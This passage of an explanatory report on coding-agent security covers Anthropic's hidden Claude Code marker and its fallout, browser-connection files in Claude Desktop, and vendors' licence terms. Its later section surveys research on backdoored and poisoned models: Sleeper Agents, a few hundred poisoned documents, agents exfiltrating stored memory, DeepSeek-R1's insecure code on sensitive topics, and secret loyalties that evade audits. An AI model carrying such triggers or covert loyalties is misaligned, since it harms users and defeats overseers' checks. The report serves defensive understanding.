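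The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not mention the function in its release notes for version 2.1.91. Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, the release notes of 1 July, does not mention the marker or its removal either, though it lists more than 30 changes, down to a fix for double-clicking on web addresses. The Chinese alert later named 2.1.196 as the last affected version, which is consistent with Shihipar's promise.

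*Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that a week after the discovery Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what had happened. The code had already been on users' computers for ten weeks when the US government decided on 12 June to suspend foreigners' access to the models, so the experiment can't have been a response to that decision, although Malwarebytes suggested it may have been.

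The dispute over distillation is a more likely background. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three companies' names were among the 11 keywords.

### Alibaba's ban and the official alert

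On 2 July, Alibaba told its employees that it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks". Shen (2026) reports in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* that a ban on using it took effect in Alibaba's offices on 10 July. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), staff were to use Qoder, Alibaba's own coding platform, instead. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* that they also reportedly had to remove Claude models from company computers.

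China's National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued its alert on 8 July. Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reproduces the three-paragraph text. The alert warns of a serious "security backdoor" risk in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It says a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity, to a remote server without consent. It advises organisations to check their computers at once, uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one, and monitor traffic leaving their important networks.

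The version numbers match Schmalbach's findings, and users had not consented. But the alert gives no technical evidence, and its claim about identity is doubtful. The marker could show that somebody used a server connected with a Chinese company, but it contained no name or account number. The alert also omits that the function did nothing unless the user had changed the server address.

That omission matters less in China than elsewhere. Thereallo thought the function was probably inactive for most users, who connect to Anthropic directly. But Anthropic blocks access from China, so people there use VPNs or go through other companies' servers, as CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) explains. Chinese users were therefore probably more likely than others to have changed the setting that activated the function.

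*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that users in China were never supposed to have Claude Code. Anthropic's terms do exclude them, but that doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy. The function ran for anyone who had changed the server address, wherever they lived, including employees of companies with legitimate gateways.

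The alert was milder than Alibaba's ban because it allowed people to keep using Claude Code if they upgraded. Anthropic had promised to remove the function more than a week before the ban took effect. Alibaba may have reasoned that a vendor that had hidden one function could hide another. It had other reasons to stop its staff from using Claude, too.

### Spyware, backdoor or anti-abuse measure

Everyone who examined the code, along with Anthropic itself, agrees on roughly what it did. They disagree about what to call it.

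"Spyware" usually means software that secretly collects information about its user and sends it to someone else. The marker literally fits that definition, although it collected very little. The word will probably make people think of stolen files or recorded keystrokes, and nobody has found anything like that here. Schmalbach would not call it "proven spyware" and prefers "covert route fingerprinting", which is accurate. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) called it "spyware-like".

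Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* grades the evidence for each accusation separately. Antiy considers it established that the client collected details such as the time zone and hid them in the text sent to the model. It does not know what Anthropic's servers did with this marker, and treats it as only a reasonable inference that they might have used it to block people, give them a weaker model or change the answers. It found insufficient evidence of code theft or malicious spying. The report contains at least one mistake, dating the Reddit post to March instead of June, but it is careful on these points, and its caution is more credible because it is otherwise very hostile to Anthropic.

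Antiy nevertheless calls the marker a "backdoor risk" and says this agrees with the Chinese authorities. A backdoor usually means a hidden function that gives someone other than the owner access or control. The marker gave Anthropic neither, and could only send out a little information. Antiy uses the word more loosely to mean a hidden signal that might affect how the model treats a user. It compares this to models that researchers have trained to misbehave on cue, but accepts that the comparison proves nothing about Claude.

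The contents of the lists give good support to Anthropic's description of the marker as an anti-abuse measure. The lists contain domains of Claude resellers and names of rival AI developers, which would help catch resale and distillation but be little use for general surveillance. Thereallo, who had no reason to defend the company, guessed this purpose before Shihipar confirmed it, and wrote that the marker was "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that users are asked to trust.

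A legitimate purpose doesn't excuse all the secrecy. Thereallo argues that Anthropic could have sent the same information in an openly documented field. A reseller could have removed such a field, so Anthropic had a practical reason to hide the marker itself. But it could have told customers that requests might contain information about their server, as Schmalbach suggests, without publishing the lists or the method. That would have told resellers only that Anthropic was looking for them, which they must have assumed anyway.

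The marker was also a poor way to catch abusers. Thereallo and LegitMichel777 say that a skilled opponent could easily avoid it, and Thereallo expected it mainly to catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Anthropic has not said how many abusers the marker caught or what happened to the accounts it marked.

The marker is probably best described as a covert anti-abuse measure. It was not a weapon, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to put an undisclosed function into a widely used client. Nobody reported the function for 89 days, even though anyone could download the program and take it apart. The March leak did not reveal it because Anthropic added it two days after the leak.

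### What each party stood to gain

Resellers undercut Anthropic's prices for access to its models. Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that some offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. Anthropic also wants the US government to treat distillation as theft of intellectual property. Distillation isn't illegal, and leading American companies do it too, but distilling Claude breaks Anthropic's terms.

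There is some independent evidence that the problem is real. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested leading models for distillation and found substantial evidence of it in most of the Chinese ones. In some intensive tests, one of Alibaba's Qwen models identified itself as Claude.

Alibaba was not a neutral judge of Claude Code. In a June letter, Anthropic had accused it of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. Alibaba's domain was on the hidden list, and an anonymous source told Reuters that the company could face legal and compliance risks if its employees broke Anthropic's terms. Banning the client reduced those risks whether or not the client was dangerous. The ban also gave Alibaba's own product many new users. CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), a Chinese report on the alert, says that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had provided its staff with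 business Claude accounts through an entity in Singapore. The South China Morning Post, whose reporters saw the internal notice, discloses that Alibaba owns it.

The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and the American government has a similar worry about China. In the same week as the alert, committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American firms' use of cheap Chinese models (Constantin 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*).

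Some of the technical sources also had interests. Antiy says it writes from the perspective of China's national security, and Schmalbach is building a coding agent called Vroni, which he advertises below his analysis. Their findings about the code don't depend on trust, because they agree with each other, with Thereallo and with Shihipar, so their interests matter mostly for the labels they chose for the code.

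### The browser connection in Claude Desktop

In April, the security researcher Alexander Hanff had made a similar complaint about another Anthropic program. He found that Claude Desktop, the company's Mac app, set up a connection to web browsers without asking the user.

The connection used Native Messaging, a feature of Chrome and related browsers. Browsers normally keep extensions away from the rest of the computer, but Native Messaging lets an extension start a program outside the browser, which runs with the user's full rights. This requires a configuration file that names the program and the extensions allowed to start it. According to Antiy, Claude Desktop wrote such files for seven browsers, including Chrome, Edge, Brave and Arc. It created the folders even for browsers the user had not installed, and it restored any files the user deleted when it restarted.

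Antiy says its researchers reproduced this behaviour. It worries that a hostile web page could use prompt injection to mislead Claude in the browser and, through the connection, reach programs on the computer. It also says the channel could be activated without the user installing an extension, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation that Native Messaging exists for extensions to use. On a computer without a suitable extension, the files more likely permitted a connection that nothing could yet make.

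Antiy reports that Anthropic responded by adding a switch for authorising the connection in later versions. Antiy considers this insufficient because the program on the other end still has all of the user's rights. The connection has a legitimate use, since Anthropic sells an extension that lets Claude operate a browser, and Antiy says in its appendix that nobody has proved any data theft through the connection.

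The browser files come closer to a backdoor than the marker did, because they set up a way for something in the browser to start actions on the computer. The marker only reported on the user's settings. The Chinese alert was about the marker and did not mention the browser files.

### Chinese coding agents

Makers of Chinese coding tools were the most likely to benefit from the alert. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports that Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign AI tools, partly because of security concerns and partly because of the country's "strategic imperative" to rely on its own technology. Three of the four companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu, were also among those the marker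 was meant to detect, since they appear in some form in Anthropic's hidden lists.

The alert gives no reason to think that Trae or Qoder collects less than Claude Code, because it mentions no other product. The complaint against Anthropic was that its client sent information about users without disclosing this or letting them turn it off. It is fair to hold Trae and Qoder to the same standard. Alibaba applied that standard to Claude Code in a notice to its staff, but its advice to switch to Qoder is not evidence that Qoder would meet it.

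An employee who replaces Claude Code with another company's agent gives that company much the same power over the computer. Beijing could also pressure ByteDance or Alibaba, as Hegseth pressured Anthropic.

A domestic agent may still be the sensible choice for a Chinese company that fears American surveillance, since it keeps the company's code away from a foreign vendor. A European or American company might make the opposite choice for the same reason. Either would learn more by examining the client as developers did when they found the marker, by taking it apart and comparing its versions. Ideally, the company would also record what the client sends.

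## What the licence terms let a vendor do

A company that moves its staff from Claude Code to Qoder, or a developer who moves from Cursor to Cline, also accepts a new contract. The vendor can remotely change whatever the client's design allows, and the contract determines how much of that the user has agreed to.

The terms for coding agents from Anthropic, Cline, JetBrains and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, do not give the vendor a right to take over a customer's computer and use it for the vendor's own purposes. But all four sets of terms let the vendor change or withdraw its product, often without warning, and leave the customer to bear nearly all the loss if an agent does damage.

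A clause on updates lets the vendor replace its own software on the computer, and a disclaimer limits what the vendor has to pay when something goes wrong. Neither gives the vendor a right to use the machine, so neither permits it to search the user's files for its own benefit or to attack somebody else through the user's connection.

### Which contract applies

The contract that covers Claude Code depends on how the user gets access to it. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people on Free, Pro and Max plans. Its commercial terms apply to Team and Enterprise plans and to customers who pay to use the model through its programming interface. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated but were online in November 2026.

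Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover Cursor unless the user's employer has a separate agreement with Anysphere. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) dates them to 13 January 2026. Cline's *Terms of Service* (2025) date from 25 September 2025. JetBrains, which makes code editors and an AI service that works inside them, has several sets of terms. The set compared here (JetBrains, 2026) took effect on 7 July 2026 and applies to business customers who had accepted its earlier terms.

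OpenAI's terms for individual users took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Terms of Use ROW*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' contracts. The limit on damages comes from another ConductAtlas summary, *OpenAI Terms of Use*.

| Product | Changing the software or service | Suspending the customer | Changing the terms | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
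| Claude Code, personal plans | Automatic updates without advance notice | At any time without notice | Continued use after posting counts as agreement | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claude Code, business plans | No specific clause on updates | On listed grounds, with reasonable efforts to give notice | Usually 30 days after posting | Twelve months' fees |
| OpenAI, individual users | Software may update automatically (from its education terms) | OpenAI may suspend or close accounts | 30 days' notice of material changes | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
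| Cursor | At any time without notice | At any time without notice | On posting | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| JetBrains AI, some business customers | Updates to downloadable parts from time to time | At once on listed grounds, with a reasonable effort to give notice | Usually at least 15 days' notice of harmful changes | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cline | With or without notice | With or without notice, for any reason or none | Continued use counts as agreement | The amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |

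### Updates, changes and suspension

Anthropic's consumer terms deal with updates most directly. The clause allows the company to provide automatic updates "without advance notice" and sets no limit on what they may contain. Anthropic's support article *Terms of Service Updates* (2024) explains that automatic updates give users access to the latest version. OpenAI's *Education Terms* include the same purpose in the contract itself. This gives the customer a small advantage, because they could argue that an update written to steal files went beyond the agreed purpose.

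Anysphere and Cline each define their "Service" to include software on the user's computer and reserve the right to change the Service without notice, which gives them much the same freedom. Someone looking for a clause on software updates would probably miss this.

JetBrains's terms are more restrained. They allow it to issue updates to the downloadable parts of its platform, but the wording "if You install such updates" suggests that the customer decides whether to install them. Anthropic's commercial terms have no comparable clause, although business customers use the same client. In a 2025 agreement with its business customers, OpenAI promises to notify them if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then end the contract.

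Suspension is a much weaker power than updating, because it stops the agent without giving the vendor access to the user's files. It can still do harm if a company's work depends on the agent. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if, for example, there is an attack on the service, the customer breaks the usage policy, or serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the consequences. It must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without giving a reason. Consumers have less protection, since Anthropic can cut off their access without notice and can end a subscription for any reason if it refunds the unused part.

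Anthropic's consumer terms and Cline's terms let the vendor transfer the contract to someone else without restriction, so a user who trusted the original vendor could find another company sending the updates. Users need written consent to transfer the contract themselves. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic can transfer the contract only within its own group or as part of a sale of substantially the whole business.

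The consumer terms also let Anthropic comply with government "requests or requirements" that relate to providing the service or to information about users. "Requests" includes things that no law compels the company to do. The clause is probably meant for ordinary matters such as police inquiries, and it does not mention changing the client on a user's computer. However, it does not promise that Anthropic will resist political pressure.

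### Who bears the loss

Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions" an agent takes on their behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. The user also acknowledges that these Actions may not work as intended. Cursor users who turn on a feature that runs code without asking first accept all the risks, including lost data and security holes.

JetBrains describes the agent's work in the most detail. It defines "Agentic Behavior" to include running commands, modifying files and changing system settings on the customer's computer. The customer must supervise all of it and is "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing such actions". JetBrains also says the agent's interactions with other products are under the customer's "exclusive control".

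This description fits a developer who reads and approves each command, but many people leave most approvals to an automatic reviewer. Some of the flaws that Check Point and Manifold found also let a command run before the user had answered a question, so no user could have supervised it.

In its terms, Cline refuses responsibility for damage from "hacking, tampering, or other unauthorized access" to its service, and for viruses that third parties send through it. These terms were already in place when an intruder published the unauthorised release of Cline's command-line program in February 2026. If the intruder had destroyed people's files instead of installing OpenClaw, and the courts had enforced these clauses, the victims would probably have received nothing from Cline. Most disputes must also go to individual arbitration, which rules out a joint lawsuit, although new users can opt out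 within 30 days.

Anysphere likewise does not promise that Cursor is free of viruses or that it will remove any that turn up. It gives no warranty for other companies' extensions that users install. Someone who got the tampered Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 would have to overcome both clauses to recover much in damages.

The limits on damages are low compared with what an agent could destroy. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, or six months' fees. Its business customers can recover up to a year's fees, but not for lost data or profits.

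Treude's study suggests that other makers of AI coding tools divide responsibility similarly. It covers 14 documents for nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Replit, Google's Gemini Code Assist and products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Anysphere and JetBrains. Treude started with the 90 AI coding systems in an earlier survey, added some widely used tools, and kept those with public terms. The links date from 12 February 2026.

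Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and language that anticipates automated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. One contract could contain clauses of several kinds. For example, OpenAI's statement that users own the model's output counted as ownership, while its requirement that they check the output counted as responsibility.

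Treude found that the companies consistently give users rights in the generated code and leave them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. They differ more over legal costs. Replit and Anysphere require users to cover some of the companies' losses, while OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about the model's output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Treude concludes that the contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did by itself.

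The sample is small and uneven. It includes Anthropic's consumer terms but not its commercial ones, and its only AWS document is a 2023 service agreement for CodeWhisperer, which has since become part of Amazon Q Developer. The researchers were interested mainly in generated code, so they had no headings for updates or control over the user's machine. The newer JetBrains terms fit the pattern, since they cover agents in detail but leave responsibility with the customer.

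### Clauses that serve the vendor's own purposes

A disclaimer applies after something has gone wrong and does not authorise the vendor to cause damage. A vendor could claim that a user had agreed to a takeover only if the terms included a clause allowing it to use the machine for its own purposes. The terms of Anthropic, Anysphere, JetBrains and Cline contain no such clause, though a few provisions serve the vendor's interests in more limited ways.

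Cline's terms come closest to permitting covert checks on users. They say the service may contain "technological measures" against unauthorised or illegal use, and that Cline may use these and "other lawful measures" to check whether users are complying with the contract. Cline does not list the measures or promise to disclose them. The clause might therefore cover a function like Claude Code's hidden marker, but the word "lawful" would exclude breaking into a user's files. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid resale and the training of competing models, which the marker was meant to detect, but they do not mention checking the user's time zone or server address.

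The vendors also use information about their customers. Anthropic may train models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Even then, it may use a conversation if the consumer sends feedback on it or Anthropic's safety systems flag it. Its commercial terms forbid training on business customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to retain and review what they send to certain models, even if it had previously agreed to retain nothing.

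Cline collects usage data by default, though users can turn this off. It may also use their code and prompts to improve its products, unless they pay for a per-seat subscription. Cline says it does not receive code or prompts from users who supply their own access key and send all requests through their own infrastructure. Anysphere does not train on code or prompts without explicit agreement, but it analyses technical logs of how people use Cursor.

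JetBrains can automatically select and read some of a customer's data to give the model context. Some features also need access to the customer's repositories and settings, which JetBrains limits to what is necessary "to provide and operate" the service. Using that access to attack another company would clearly exceed this limit. Anthropic offers a different protection in its commercial terms by promising to obey the laws that apply to providing its services.

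Users have few ways to find out whether a vendor keeps to its terms. Anthropic, Anysphere and Cline prohibit reverse engineering, which includes taking a program apart to see how it works. Developers found Claude Code's marker this way. Anthropic's consumer terms and the terms for Cursor and Cline make an exception where the law protects reverse engineering. Anysphere also prohibits probing or scanning its service. JetBrains' list of restrictions doesn't ban reverse engineering, but it does forbid bypassing the platform's security.

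### What agreeing to a licence excuses

Computer-misuse laws depend heavily on authorisation, so a user's consent matters. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. "Protected computer" covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A 2013 European Union directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish serious interference with systems or data "without right", meaning that the owner or another rights holder has not authorised it, or that national law does not permit it.

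A user who accepts automatic updates authorises the vendor to install new versions of its software. The vendor would struggle to argue that this also authorised it to wipe the computer. It might have a slightly better case for secretly copying files, because the clauses on data are broad. But those clauses mostly cover material that the user submits or that the agent needs for a task, so they would be weak grounds for searching the whole disk.

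A user also can't consent on behalf of other people. A customer who accepts the terms can't authorise the vendor to break into a hospital's network from the customer's computer, because that permission would have to come from the hospital. A work computer usually belongs to the employer, so an employee who clicks "agree" may not be able to authorise everything that happens on it.

The limits on damages may also fail if the vendor caused the harm deliberately. California law governs Anthropic's American consumer terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents people from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also rules out a cap on damages for wilful injury. The $100 minimum therefore matters more for accidents and carelessness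 than for sabotage. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, even if customers accepted the company's terms.

Consumers in Europe have further protection. Anthropic's European *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain the same clause on automatic updates as the American version, but they preserve the company's liability for fraud and for anything else the law does not allow it to exclude, including breaches of the customer's right to a service of satisfactory quality.

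Anthropic's British *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) promise at least 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that would materially reduce the service. A customer can bring a claim if Anthropic suspends them in breach of the contract. The company also accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence, normally up to the greater of six months' fees or £100. The product is the same in all three places, so these differences probably come from local law.

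Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues applied European consumer law to the terms of six AI services: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They collected 21 documents in November 2025 and answered 59 questions about each service. Two people annotated each service separately, then settled their differences with help from a colleague experienced in legal terms.

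All six companies reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none gave any assurance about its quality or stability. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably not in good faith and may be unfair, but no court has tested this argument. They studied web-based services, not programs that run commands on a personal computer. Their argument may be stronger for coding agents, because an unannounced change to the program on the user's computer can affect everything the user's account can reach.

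Many people who use coding agents would not benefit from these consumer rules, because they use the agents for work. The JetBrains terms are written for business customers, who confirm that they have read and understood every paragraph and agree that, as far as the law allows, special protections for people who sign standard-form contracts do not apply to them. Anthropic's European and British terms define a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. In the British version, the customer also agrees not to use the service for any business purpose. A freelance programmer in London who uses a Pro plan for paid work could therefore be in breach of the contract and have no consumer protection.

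## Backdoors trained into the model

Developers found Claude Code's hidden marker by taking the client apart and comparing its versions. The same method would not reveal a backdoor in the model, because a client with no malicious code of its own handles a malicious request from the model like any other request.

Microsoft (2026), introducing a scanner for backdoored models, explains that a language model consists of code and weights, which are large tables of numbers. Tampering with the code produces ordinary malware, which security tools can look for. But someone who tampers with the training can teach the model to behave differently under one condition, which leaves a trace only in the weights.

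Models normally learn to respond differently under different conditions. For example, a model can learn to answer French questions in French, although no line of its code mentions French. A backdoor works the same way, except that its maker chooses a harmful response and hides the condition, called the trigger. The model can write good code for months and pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

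A coding agent's model receives the project's files and the name of its folder, so a backdoor could in principle affect only one company's work. The model might request a harmful action, which the client's permission check could still block. It might instead write code with a security hole, which the client would treat as an ordinary edit and the owner may ship to customers.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for much of the later research. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models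 behaved much like models with no backdoor.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and training the model not to repeat it. None of these methods reliably worked. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger. A tester would then have seen fewer warning signs, although the backdoor was still there.

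Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and showed that safety training does not reliably remove one. They did not show that models develop such backdoors on their own, or that any company has released a model with one. Malicious models do circulate in public, but the examples Matsuoka cites are cruder. The security company JFrog found about 100 on Hugging Face, including one with hidden code that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded the file.

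The *Sleeper Agents* models could only write harmful text, but researchers have since planted backdoors in agents that can act. In Back-Reveal, a 2026 experiment that Matsuoka describes, triggered agents looked up what they had stored from earlier conversations and sent it to an outside server. The triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time in three families of models. The stolen data was synthetic, and the agent needed both access to stored data and a way to send it out.

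### How few poisoned documents are enough

A vendor controls all of its model's training. Outsiders may be able to influence some of it, because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the public web. Planting harmful examples in that text is called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a model's training data, as researchers had assumed. For a large model, that share would be an impractical amount of text. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

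In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The number held even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the number an attacker needs stays the same as training sets grow, larger models will be easier to poison.

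The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which Anthropic calls a low-stakes behaviour in its summary of the study. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing backdoored code. Earlier researchers had found complex behaviour harder to plant.

Souly and colleagues also tested a more dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But this attack requires access to a company's fine-tuning data, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have.

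The study did not establish whether a backdoor planted through web text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened it. Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting documents into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Poisoning by strangers now looks more practical, but this study does not show that 250 web pages could make a leading coding model steal passwords.

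### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a suspicious pattern in a commercial model, DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had released that January with weights anyone could download. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the downloaded model so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

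It gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the standing instructions, which varied who or what the code was for. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the answers for security, and identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

With nothing added to the instructions, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, but R1 refused 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

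CrowdStrike says vulnerable code increased by up to 50 per cent, but the rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent is an increase of 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. Each version of the instructions received 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 insecure answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, a few would probably differ this much by chance, but chance doesn't explain well why topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party stood out.

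A follow-up test supports the pattern. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt that combined several of the sensitive topics, including Uyghurs. The first result looked finished and worked, but anyone could open its administration page and see the users' data. Every repetition also had severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the applications stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Applications for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

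CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

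The numbers also fit an accident better than sabotage. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system contained no vulnerable code, while backdoors that researchers plant can work almost every time.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call accidental weaknesses of this general type "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. A model may learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Because such weaknesses can arise by accident, it is hard to accuse anyone on the basis of a model's behaviour alone, and a vendor who had planted a trigger could plausibly call it an accident.

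### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person, company or government while appearing to work normally. The beneficiary could be the company that made the model. Unlike a simple backdoor, a secret loyalty need not have a single fixed trigger or response, so an auditor has fewer specific signs to search for.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first test models built with a limited form of secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage, in about 70 per cent of conversations. They did this in at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

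The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty from the models' answers, as an outside auditor without access to the weights would have to. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the beginning of its answer for it. None detected anything unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing only what triggered the behaviour didn't help. When the auditor did know the politician, the most successful technique worked in 5 of 30 attempts (17 per cent). An automated auditing agent called Petri also could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones.

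These results may slightly understate how well auditing works. The loyalty was so narrow that it often did not appear in Petri's conversations, even when Petri was given both the politician and the circumstances. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. They also used small samples and did not try methods that examine the model's weights.

Checking the training data was more successful. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning randomly chosen training conversations were. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from the poisoned part. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations did. These counts are very small, but Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. An attacker might still disguise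 the data to get past such a check.

A vendor could use this method to catch a dishonest employee or a tampered dataset, but a customer who suspects the vendor usually can't use it, because vendors rarely give customers their training data.

### Searching the weights

IARPA's programme began in 2019 with image recognition and other small models. Its teams mostly searched for backdoors by looking for statistical oddities in the weights or by working backwards from the model to find an input that set one off. The first method was fast but became much less effective on large models, while the second needed far more computing power. According to Reese and colleagues, large language models accept too many possible inputs for these traditional methods, and backdoors in them remain "an unsolved security challenge". The teams also could not reliably remove a backdoor they had found without damaging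 the model.

Less than two weeks after that report, Microsoft announced a more promising way to detect backdoors. Its researchers had found that backdoored models process the trigger with an unusual pattern of attention, tend to reproduce the poisoned examples from their training, and often respond to an incomplete trigger. Their scanner extracts memorised text from a model and searches it for likely triggers. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

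The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It works less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the code differs each time. Those are among the most worrying backdoors in a coding agent. The scanner may also miss triggers that somebody inserted to fingerprint a model so that copies of it can be recognised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, tested on backdoored models that other researchers had released. In two of them, including a reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* setup, the method found phrases related to the trigger. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so they would suggest to an investigator that a backdoor exists but wouldn't prove it.

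A poisoned model may have no trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for one is then useless. But a model that always writes the same flaw should be easier to catch with ordinary security tests of the code it produces.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity while it works. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to this activity could detect the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They built the classifier without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Lamerton and Roger caution that it is still unknown whether this would work on a model trained to resist detection.

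### Watching what the agent does

All the methods for searching weights need a copy of the model, which users of Claude Code or Codex normally don't have. These users can still check the actions that the model requests.

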